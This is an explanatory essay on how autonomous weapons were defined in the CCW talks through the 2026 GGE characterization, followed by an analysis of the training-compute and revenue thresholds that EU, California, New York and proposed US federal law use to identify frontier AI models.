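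Britain's promise not to develop autonomous weapons barely restricted it under its own definition. The campaign group Article 36 argued in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* that the promise would have been very welcome if the definition had been less far-fetched. The doctrine acknowledges that its definitions are "tied to UK policy on the use of autonomous weapons". After a House of Lords committee criticised the wording, the ministry signalled some flexibility, according to Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018). The ministry later withdrew the doctrine.

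The American definition is broad despite the country's very large arsenal, but it is still consistent with self-interest. It leads only to an internal review, and it exempts mines and defensive guns, which the United States already had. A government can accept a broad definition when the duty attached to it is light. Self-interest therefore explains the pattern fairly well, though some narrow definitions may have been sincere. A naval officer may honestly see the Phalanx as a fast machine for shooting down missiles, with little in common with a robot that picks its own enemies.

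Supporters of a broad definition replied that it need not lead to a broad ban. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that Switzerland told the GGE's 2017 meeting that regulation might need a narrower definition but discussion did not. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) proposes an agreement that would prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and restrict the others. A ship's defence gun could then fall within the definition and remain lawful, subject to limits on its targets and where its crew used it.

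China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) also divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones, but a weapon is clearly unacceptable only if it has all five features from the 2018 list. Each country would decide for itself how to regulate the rest. Two governments can therefore agree on the two categories and still disagree about almost every real weapon, because the dispute is now about where to draw the line between the categories rather than how to define autonomy.

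A government might also doubt that a broad description would remain harmless. It could veto a ban inside the CCW, but other states could use the agreed description in separate negotiations. Norway and its partners had already gone outside the CCW to ban cluster munitions.

### Meaningful human control

A rule can also define what the human must do instead of what the machine is. At the first CCW meeting on the subject, in May 2014, delegates agreed most on the idea that people should keep "meaningful human control" over decisions to attack, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*. This approach avoids having to decide how clever a machine must be to count as autonomous. It also fits the 2018 GGE report's warning against anthropomorphising these technologies, a mistake that Britain's test of "understanding" arguably made.

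A rule about control can treat the same weapon differently in different places. A defence gun in automatic mode may be under adequate control in the open ocean, where anything approaching at missile speed is probably a missile, but not beside a busy airport. Such a rule also does not depend on a particular technology, so new kinds of software need not make it obsolete.

It is less clear what makes control meaningful. According to the ICRC (2019), supervision works only if the operator understands the situation, has enough time to intervene and has some means of doing so, such as a radio link. Often there is too little time. A missile flying at 800 metres a second reaches a ship about six seconds after coming within 5 kilometres. In practice, the crew exercises most of its control beforehand, by deciding when to switch on the automatic mode and which directions the gun may cover.

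Governments disagreed about whether such earlier decisions were enough. British policy promised that weapons would always be under human control, but under the 2017 doctrine it was enough for a person to have set the parameters of the automatic mode. The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which an officer can exercise before launch even if nobody can recall the weapon afterwards. Campaigners wanted more. Most delegations could support "meaningful human control" in principle because "meaningful" did not specify how much control was required, much as "merchant vessel" had left open the status of armed ships.

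Compliance would also be hard to verify. A foreign observer watching a drone attack cannot see whether the drone's software waited for a human decision, and the owner could remove that step with an update. Even human approval may mean little if an operator has only a few seconds to confirm each target.

### The talks from 2013 to 2023

The 2013 mandate, reproduced in UNODA's *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, provided only for an informal meeting to discuss "questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. Two more informal meetings followed, in 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the CCW's review conference set up the GGE, which first met in November 2017.

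In 2017 the United States proposed that the GGE identify the characteristics of LAWS rather than negotiate a definition. The GGE's agenda used the word "characterization", which allowed delegates to describe the weapons without committing to a legal text. According to the 2018 report, some delegations thought a working definition essential, while others did not want the lack of one to hold up the talks. The report also records that a characterization should not prejudge policy. States worried about their existing weapons had reason to want that assurance.

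Brazil and Ireland objected to the word "lethal" in 2017 because the laws of war also protect buildings and other civilian property, which an autonomous weapon could destroy without killing anyone. The word was still among the most contested elements in March 2019, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*. China defended it in its 2022 paper, arguing that a discussion that strayed from lethality would go against the CCW's goal.

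The delegations also disagreed about what the talks were for. In April 2018, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States rejected negotiations on new law, while other states wanted a treaty. That August, the delegations agreed on ten "possible guiding principles", including that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans must remain responsible because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". In 2019 the group added an eleventh, on the interaction between humans and machines, and the parties endorsed the list that November. None of the principles defines an autonomous weapon. The campaign group Article 36 (2019) noted that a year's work had added a single paragraph, and that France and Germany were now presenting the list as a political declaration.

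The GGE was supposed to agree on recommendations for the review conference of December 2021, but it could not reach consensus even on how to report its discussions, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2022 eleven states, including Argentina and the Philippines, submitted a draft treaty protocol, while the United States, Britain and four allies proposed principles and good practices instead. The *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists these and other proposals without choosing between them. Its conclusions add little to the statement that states and the people who plan attacks must obey international law.

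The 2023 report was more specific, calling on states to limit the types of targets these weapons attack and how long and over what area they operate. It also ruled out deploying any that could not comply with the law. In November 2023 the parties instructed the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Supporters of a treaty could read "instrument" as meaning a treaty, while opponents could hold out for a declaration. According to Digital Watch, the group then drafted a provisional "rolling text", which included a characterization of LAWS and went through several versions.

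## The 2026 wording on lethal autonomous weapons and what it settled

In September 2026, after more than a decade of talks, the GGE agreed on a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons. Two months later the parties to the CCW still could not agree to negotiate binding rules for them.

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced the rolling text in 2024 and revised it many times. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, describes one week in which In den Bosch rewrote the characterization and, by Friday, delegates were discussing another version from the ICRC. The final report is dated 4 September 2026. That evening In den Bosch proposed that the delegates "stop the clock", and they reached agreement overnight.

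### How the drafts changed

Paragraph 25 of the report contains the characterization. Its opening sentence describes the weapons, and its subparagraphs cover (a) what humans decide in advance, (b) uses that kill nobody, and (c) later changes to the wording. The table compares the adopted text with two drafts, one from GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) and one from June 2026.

| Element | December 2025 | June 2026 | Adopted, September 2026 |
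|---|---|---|---|
| Link between the parts | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components | Weapons and "functionally integrated technological components" | Weapons and components "operating together" |
| Tasks | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | The same | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Killing | Not in the opening sentence | Not in the opening sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
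| Human role | No intervention by an operator "in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention by "a human operating the system" | No intervention by "a human being operating the system" |
| Choices made in advance | Setting a target's parameters does not exclude a weapon | Choosing a "specific target or group of targets" does exclude it | The same, but the group must also be "specific" |

The 2024 draft had used the phrase "integrated combination". Early versions also covered a weapon that either identified or selected its target, but later ones cover only a weapon that does both and then attacks. Norway called this a big concession. If software finds possible targets but an officer chooses among them, the system now falls outside the characterization.

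South Africa wanted to go further and require that a weapon "positively identify" its target. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway sympathised but pointed out that this would exclude the most worrying weapons, those too crude to identify anything reliably.

### "Lethal" and "capable of"

Until the last week, the drafts mentioned killing only in the name of the weapons and in subparagraph (b), under which a weapon still met the definition if it was used only to injure people or damage objects. The United States, Israel and India wanted to add "with lethal force" to the opening sentence. Russia proposed "causing death to a person", arguing that the text would otherwise cover attacks that damaged only infrastructure, which it considered outside the group's mandate. France and Austria answered that the laws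 of war have no category of lethality. Norway objected that if a weapon met the definition only when it killed somebody, nobody could classify it before it was used.

The phrase the group adopted, "in a way that results in loss of life", probably excludes little beyond devices such as a drone that catches other drones in a net, although it looks like a victory for Russia. A United Nations transcript records several understandings of paragraph 25 that In den Bosch read out on the final evening. By his account, the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of attack. A weapon therefore needs only the ability to kill, whether a particular shot hits a crew or an empty radar van. Almost any missile or armed drone has that ability.

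Israel, India and China also wanted the text to refer to what a weapon is designed to do. Israel noted that states had already accepted such language in other CCW protocols, including the one on blinding lasers. In den Bosch replied that the protocol in question was "not the protocol that is above my bed at home". India, for which the point was not a red line, said the problem was a different phrase, "primarily designed", in the protocol on incendiary weapons. That phrase lets an army argue that a white phosphorus shell, which burns people badly, is primarily designed to make smoke.

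Norway answered that "design intent is a very fickle thing to prove". Engineers design most weapons to produce a physical effect, such as a blast, which soldiers can use against people or equipment. A test of intent to kill would thus have limited the text to anti-personnel weapons. In den Bosch said in a statement on the last evening that the group had considered but not adopted wording based on a system's purpose or primary function.

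Under a capability test, an accuser does not have to prove what the designer intended, but the test covers functions that nobody uses. A ship's gun with an automatic mode meets the test even if the captain always keeps it on manual. A software update can also add or remove the capability overnight.

### "Operating together" and Sari's objection

A drone, a distant radar and a computer in a third place may act as a single weapon. Russia wanted the characterization to cover systems spread out like this as well as single units. Israel feared that "functionally integrated" would cover outside sources of information that a weapon merely uses, and suggested "integral" components instead. The United States also disliked the phrase, because it cared that the functions were integrated.

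In den Bosch replaced the phrase with "operating together" and told the delegates that this "ultimately conveys the same meaning" while avoiding a term they understood in different ways. The international lawyer Aurel Sari doubts that the meaning is the same in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Under the old wording, a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to operate. For example, a missile battery may use data from a military weather station but can fire without them, so the station was not part of the weapon. "Operating together" can describe a much looser connection.

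Sari is mainly concerned about networks. One sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and a third unit may fire, and they may exchange roles in the next attack. No one can then say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. Read literally, "capable" makes this worse, because a sensor might count if it could merely contribute to an attack. Governments might then have to give radars and computers the legal review that Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires for new weapons. India also worried that most of these components have more civilian than military uses.

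Even read literally, paragraph 25 describes a combination that can carry out all three tasks, so a radar by itself is not an autonomous weapon. It is harder to say whether the radar is part of one, and the chair's assurance that the meaning had not changed does not resolve this. Sari does not think the wording's breadth is necessarily a flaw, but he finds it unclear whether the delegates intended the consequences.

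### Choosing a "specific group of targets"

The longest argument was about how much a person must decide for a weapon not to count as autonomous. Some governments wanted the definition to exclude familiar weapons, such as ships' defence guns and "fire-and-forget" missiles, which guide themselves to a target after launch. The June draft therefore excluded a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine its specific target or group of targets. It kept a sentence under which a system is not excluded merely because people designed or programmed it, or determined a set of potential targets.

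Pakistan warned that the exclusion could cancel the sentence before it, because officers usually define a group of targets by its characteristics. For example, they might launch a munition against "all tanks in this valley" that searches for hours and chooses which tanks to hit. If those tanks are a group that the officers have determined, the munition is not autonomous under the definition, even though the talks were held because of weapons like this.

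The ICRC proposed the wording "group of specific targets", so that officers would have to identify each target in the group. Brazil, Switzerland, Austria and Norway preferred this version, but Russia rejected it. In den Bosch kept "specific group of targets" and put an explanation on the record that gives Pakistan most of what it wanted. Under that explanation, the phrase means a group that the attackers determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they specify only a category and the system decides which members to attack, the system still falls within the characterization.

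This is close to the distinction in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 between a particular formation of tanks and a model of tank. Sari's 2026 working paper on target selection still takes the American definition from the directive's January 2023 version.

Of the weapons compared earlier, paragraph 25 covers the loitering munition that hunts for any radar of a given type, but not the drone that finishes an attack on the target its pilot chose. It also seems to cover a ship's defence gun in automatic mode, because the crew sets the directions the gun covers but the gun selects which objects to shoot at. If so, the exclusion does not protect one of the weapons that some governments had in mind. A sea mine may also be covered, if sensing a ship's noise or magnetic field counts as identifying the ship. China had argued that weapons in use for a long time should not count.

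The chair's explanation depends entirely on who determined the targets, and Brazil pointed to a gap in it. A munition may have a specific target but circle for hours or days before finding it, by which time civilians may have moved into the area. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if the operators also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement", and Switzerland supported the addition.

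The opening sentence also leaves some doubt about whether a weapon counts if an operator watches it and can stop it. Because the test is what the system can do without intervention, a weapon that could attack without approval probably counts even under supervision. China's 2018 list covered only weapons that nobody could stop, so China accepted a far broader text in 2026 than it had once proposed.

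### A description without duties

It helped that the characterization has no consequences by itself. Pakistan told the meeting that paragraph 25 does not prohibit, permit or require anything, so its wording did not have to be watertight. Subparagraph (c) also allows states to modify the characterization later and to include or exclude particular types of weapon.

Türkiye went further in a statement shortly before the report's adoption. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations and that the characterization is "descriptive". It takes "must" in other paragraphs to mean only what each state's existing obligations require. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I and did not want the report to bring in that treaty's duties indirectly. It also said that references to human control do not require constant direct control of a weapon, and that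 the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

### What the delegates removed

The rest of the report prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others, but is weaker than the drafts. Under the December 2025 text, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. They could keep only the minimum needed for training and developing countermeasures.

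In den Bosch deleted this paragraph on 3 September. According to a United Nations transcript from that morning, he said that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He did not name the delegations, but Türkiye had complained three days earlier that mandatory language was replacing recommendations in this paragraph and several others. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. That afternoon, Cuba said that most of the room had supported the paragraph, according to another transcript. Chile also regretted that the text no longer gave explainability (the ability to find out why a system acted as it did) the same weight as reliability and predictability.

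Delegates cut more of the text before adopting the report. On 3 September, Peru still welcomed a provision on legal reviews for weapons that states modify after approving them. The following week, delegates discussed the adopted report at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France said the report lacked such reviews, limits on systems changing their own mission parameters, technical details of testing, and practical steps for holding people accountable. Panama regretted the absence of ethical considerations and some of the guidance on applying human judgment and control in practice. The December draft had covered all these subjects.

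Austria complained of fundamental changes brought by "a few delegations at last minute". According to a Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat, *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026), the United States and Russia opposed some of the language, and Washington sought flexibility over how people exercise judgment. In the same report, Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said that three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours". The American delegation gave a milder account, saying the group needed more time to agree on matters such as when to review a modified weapon. Washington and Moscow clearly pressed for looser wording, but it is uncertain which government brought about each deletion.

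The Americans were much more enthusiastic about paragraph 25. They said that a characterization had "long eluded us" and that this one described, in a "flexible and clear way", what was distinctive about the weapons. The ICRC had also wanted to protect the paragraph. In August, it called the July draft a "workable and principled definition" on which all the later provisions depended (ICRC, 2026).

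### "Elaborate", not "negotiate"

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the CCW, ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, the conference ended on 21 November after an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections.

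The parties agreed instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument by 2028. This wording does not require governments to accept in advance that the aim is binding rules, as a mandate to negotiate a legally binding treaty would have, so the result may be a political declaration. A treaty remains possible, but any party can still block one.

Officials presented this as progress. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though she allowed that people might see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said that the 128 parties would start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which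 asked only for "elements" of an instrument. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, had already described the September text as an important step towards regulation, in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

Campaigners compared the outcome with what most governments had asked for and criticised it. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and Human Rights Watch found it disappointing. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, told the Associated Press that the parties were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talks while the weapons "enable atrocities". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

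The critics have the stronger argument about binding rules, because agreeing on a definition did not bring Russia closer to accepting such rules. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia welcomed the report containing paragraph 25, but said in the same speech that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions on these weapons. It wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Russia objected to being bound, so better wording in paragraph 25 would not have changed its position.

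The agreement may also be weaker than it looks. Governments accepted paragraph 25 when it carried no duties, and some did so only after recording their own interpretation of it. If the parties begin to attach duties to the paragraph, a government with a weapon it covers can invoke subparagraph (c) and ask for an exclusion.

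## "Frontier model": what the compute and revenue thresholds count

A developer can calculate how much computing went into an AI model, whereas no instrument can measure a weapon's autonomy. Laws in the European Union, California and New York therefore use training compute to identify the models advanced enough to need special rules. The EU sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the two states set theirs at 10<sup>26</sup>. These numbers are precise, but people can still dispute which computing counts towards them and whose it is. The state laws also use the developer's revenue to set their scope.

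### Estimating training compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates with parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many steps again. This makes six operations per parameter per token:

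*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters at a time, and for those *P* is the number in use. *D* includes repeated text each time the model trains on it. In one of the guidelines' examples, a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so *D* is about 10 trillion.

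Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

The model is 10% below the EU threshold. If the developer then trains it on another 3 trillion tokens, perhaps of computer code, its training compute rises by 20%, or 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The total is then 1.08 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is over the EU threshold but only about a tenth of the American one.

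Developers can also calculate compute (*C*) from their hardware use. They multiply the number of chips (*N*) by the seconds of use (*L*), each chip's top speed in operations per second (*H*) and the average share of that speed achieved (*U*), so *C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*. For example, 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, averaging 40% of that speed, would take about 26 days to reach 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

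The guidelines allow either method and accept an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. For a reported figure of 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, the true figure could be from 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1.17 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so a careful developer may be over the threshold without knowing it. The margin matters little to a company that uses ten times as much compute.

### The EU's two lines

The EU AI Act requires companies that put a "general-purpose AI model" on the European market to document the model and summarise its training data, among other duties. If the model poses "systemic risk", the company must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

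Under the Act, a general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. This definition contains no number, and many small companies would struggle to apply it, so the Commission added an indicator. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters takes about this much compute, but parameter count is only a rough guide. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold because its training took only 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Another has just 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold because its developer trained it on so much text that it took 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

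The indicator is not conclusive. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training used 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can do many different tasks well. The guidelines do not bind companies, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The legal test is therefore capability, and compute serves as evidence of it. The Commission can also designate a model that is below this threshold.

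The provider of the model at 1.08 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could try to rebut the presumption. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. Developers reserve computers in advance, so the provider may know this before training starts. With the notification, it can argue that the model is less capable than the leading ones, using actual or forecast scores on standard tests as evidence. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model is 8% over presumably has a better chance than one whose model is far over.

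The provider cannot avoid the duties by arguing that its safeguards make a capable model harmless, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of carrying out those duties. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, it releases the provider from the duties, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

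### The American line

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 set the first American threshold. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. The order provided no way to rebut the classification, but it only required companies to supply information. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished its rules.

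California adopted the same number and much the same phrase later that year in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) summarises the definition as a model trained on a broad data set with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A developer whose model is above the number cannot argue that it is weaker than the leading ones, but could argue that it is too specialised to count, for example because it only predicts the weather.

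New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined frontier models as those exceeding both 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with the legislature to amend the act to bring it closer to California's. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

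The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) makes the definition almost identical to California's. The amended definition drops the cost test, so it covers any general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, whatever the training cost. This change broadened the law, even though the governor had complained that it was too broad.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would copy the three general conditions and the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold into federal law.

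The American phrase "integer or floating-point operations" avoids a small gap in the EU text, which measures compute only in floating-point operations. Computers can do some of a model's arithmetic with whole numbers, which is faster but less exact. The Commission's guidelines count all operations equally, whatever their "floating-point precision", but do not mention integers. A provider that trained a model largely with integer arithmetic could therefore argue that little of its computing counted toward the threshold.

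The European and American laws also differ on models that a company keeps for its own use. The EU definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. New York's act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, and requires the largest developers to send regulators regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

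### Which training counts

Developers call the first large training run pre-training, and in modern training several stages follow it. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to favour the attempts that score well. Some of the training text may be synthetic data, which another model has generated. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher".

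| Text | Line in operations | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Producing synthetic data | Training a distillation teacher | Effect of crossing the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, read with the guidelines | 10<sup>25</sup> | Count | Counts, unless the data are public | Does not count | A presumption, which the provider can rebut |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10<sup>26</sup> | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Settled the matter |
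| California, SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Count | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Settles the matter for a general-purpose model |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10<sup>26</sup> | Count | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The same |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10<sup>26</sup> | Count | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The same |

The EU rules are the most detailed. Their general principle is that a provider counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, but not compute spent on safety tests, failed experiments or research that only taught its staff something. In reinforcement learning, the compute used to adjust the model counts. The compute used to generate the model's attempts also counts under the general principle. Compute used to train the separate "reward model" that scores those attempts is excluded.

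For synthetic data, the provider must count the compute used to generate all the text, including any it discarded. If it generated 100 samples and kept the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, since the parameters aren't being updated. If the model with 100 billion parameters generated 6 trillion tokens for its own training, that would take 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Added to the original 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, this would put the model over the EU threshold even before it trained on any of the new text.

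The compute used to generate the same synthetic text would not count if the text were publicly accessible. The Commission excludes it because nobody can reliably tell public synthetic text from other text on the internet. But a provider near the threshold could publish its synthetic data and subtract the compute used to generate it, without making its model any less capable.

The exception for distillation leaves a larger gap. A company could spend 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on a teacher and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> on a student that can do most of what the teacher can. The teacher would exceed every threshold in the table, while the student would exceed none. The guidelines are not entirely clear about this case. They treat everything a provider develops downstream of a large pre-training run as the same model, and they list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where a model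 begins and ends. A regulator might therefore regard the student as a version of the teacher, while the provider would point to the explicit statement that a teacher's training need not count.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this problem by also covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. At $2 an hour for each chip, and with chips as fast as those in the earlier example, the student would have cost about $7 million, enough to be covered. The amended act has no such clause. The company is still a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, but another company that trained a student on the teacher's answers might not be covered at all.

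The state laws do not specify whether producing synthetic data is part of training, so the computing power a model was "trained using" might or might not include it. The California wording, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists only the original training run and later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Read strictly, the list omits data prepared before the run, but it covers only what the total "shall include", so it need not be complete.

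The FRONTIER Act counts computing used for any "substantial modification", but defines the term as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its parameters to the public. Releasing parameters takes almost no computing. The definition is also circular, since only a frontier model can have a substantial modification, and the computing used for such modifications helps determine whether a model is a frontier model.

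### When another company does the extra training

Developers often publish a model's parameters so that other companies can train it further. In the worked example, however, the original developer did the extra 20% of training itself. The EU counted all of the developer's training toward the same model, and the total passed 10<sup>25</sup>.

The result changes if a second, independent company does the same training. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used for the original model. The second company used only a fifth, so it is probably not a provider. The first company's model is still at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Neither company has to notify the Commission, even though the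 modified model has had 1.08 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training. The Commission could still designate the model.

The one-third rule is stricter when the second company cannot find out or estimate how much compute went into the original model. The company must then use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk. If the original took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a company that knew this figure could use up to 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to modify it, six times as much as a company that did not. A company that exceeds its limit takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model. The Commission expects few companies to exceed the limit at present.

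California and New York handle the same problem by defining a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the 10<sup>26</sup> test. The last condition excludes a small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, because the company has not used that much computing power itself. It also means that two unrelated companies could each contribute 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to a model without either being a frontier developer, even though the model's total would be 20% over the threshold.

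### The developer as a second criterion

Once a developer in California or New York crosses the compute threshold, its revenue determines how much the law requires of it. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with companies under common control, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (BillTrack50 gives this figure for California). New York originally identified large developers by their compute and switched to revenue when it amended the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

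In New York, every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report serious safety incidents, usually within 72 hours. Only large developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The civil fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, also apply only to large developers. A smaller developer that concealed an incident would break the law, but the section on violations does not provide for fining it.

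The act exempts universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. One clause penalises anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure, but the act defines only a "large frontier developer". This drafting error could matter in court.

Regulating companies instead of models would avoid some of the difficulties described above. If the duties applied to everything a company did, regulators would not have to decide whether a distilled student was a new model, or which model a batch of synthetic data belonged to. Many of the dangers also depend on how a company behaves. Poor security may let thieves copy several models at once, and a rushed safety team may miss problems in all of them. Revenue is easier for an outsider to check than training compute because accountants already audit it, and a revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance. Representative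 Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised the bill for focusing on a handful of companies. He said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Revenue is a poor proxy for how dangerous a company's models are, because it measures how much the company sells. A new laboratory may raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it has any customers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which experts wrote for the governor before SB 53 passed, questioned whether general measures of a developer's size were a good way to decide which developers to regulate. It favored training compute over other measures of cost and recommended combining it with other criteria.

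A finding in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. The act nevertheless adds a revenue condition to its compute threshold, so the two criteria together cover fewer developers than either would alone. A retailer with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under the act if its best model took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a laboratory without revenue has only the lighter duties even if its model took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

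### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The FRONTIER Act is meant to cover well-funded laboratories by counting what a company spends as well as what it earns. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four other members of the House on 23 July 2026.

Its two higher tiers depend on revenue and on AI-related spending, including training, security and evaluation, over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in such spending. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

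The table applies these tests to four imaginary companies, each of which has trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

| Revenue last year | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | California and New York | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $3 billion | Not large | Not large |
| $100 million | $150 million | $3 billion | Not large | Large |
| $600 million | $900 million | $800 million | Large | Not large |
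| $10 billion | $15 billion | $20 billion | Large | Very large |

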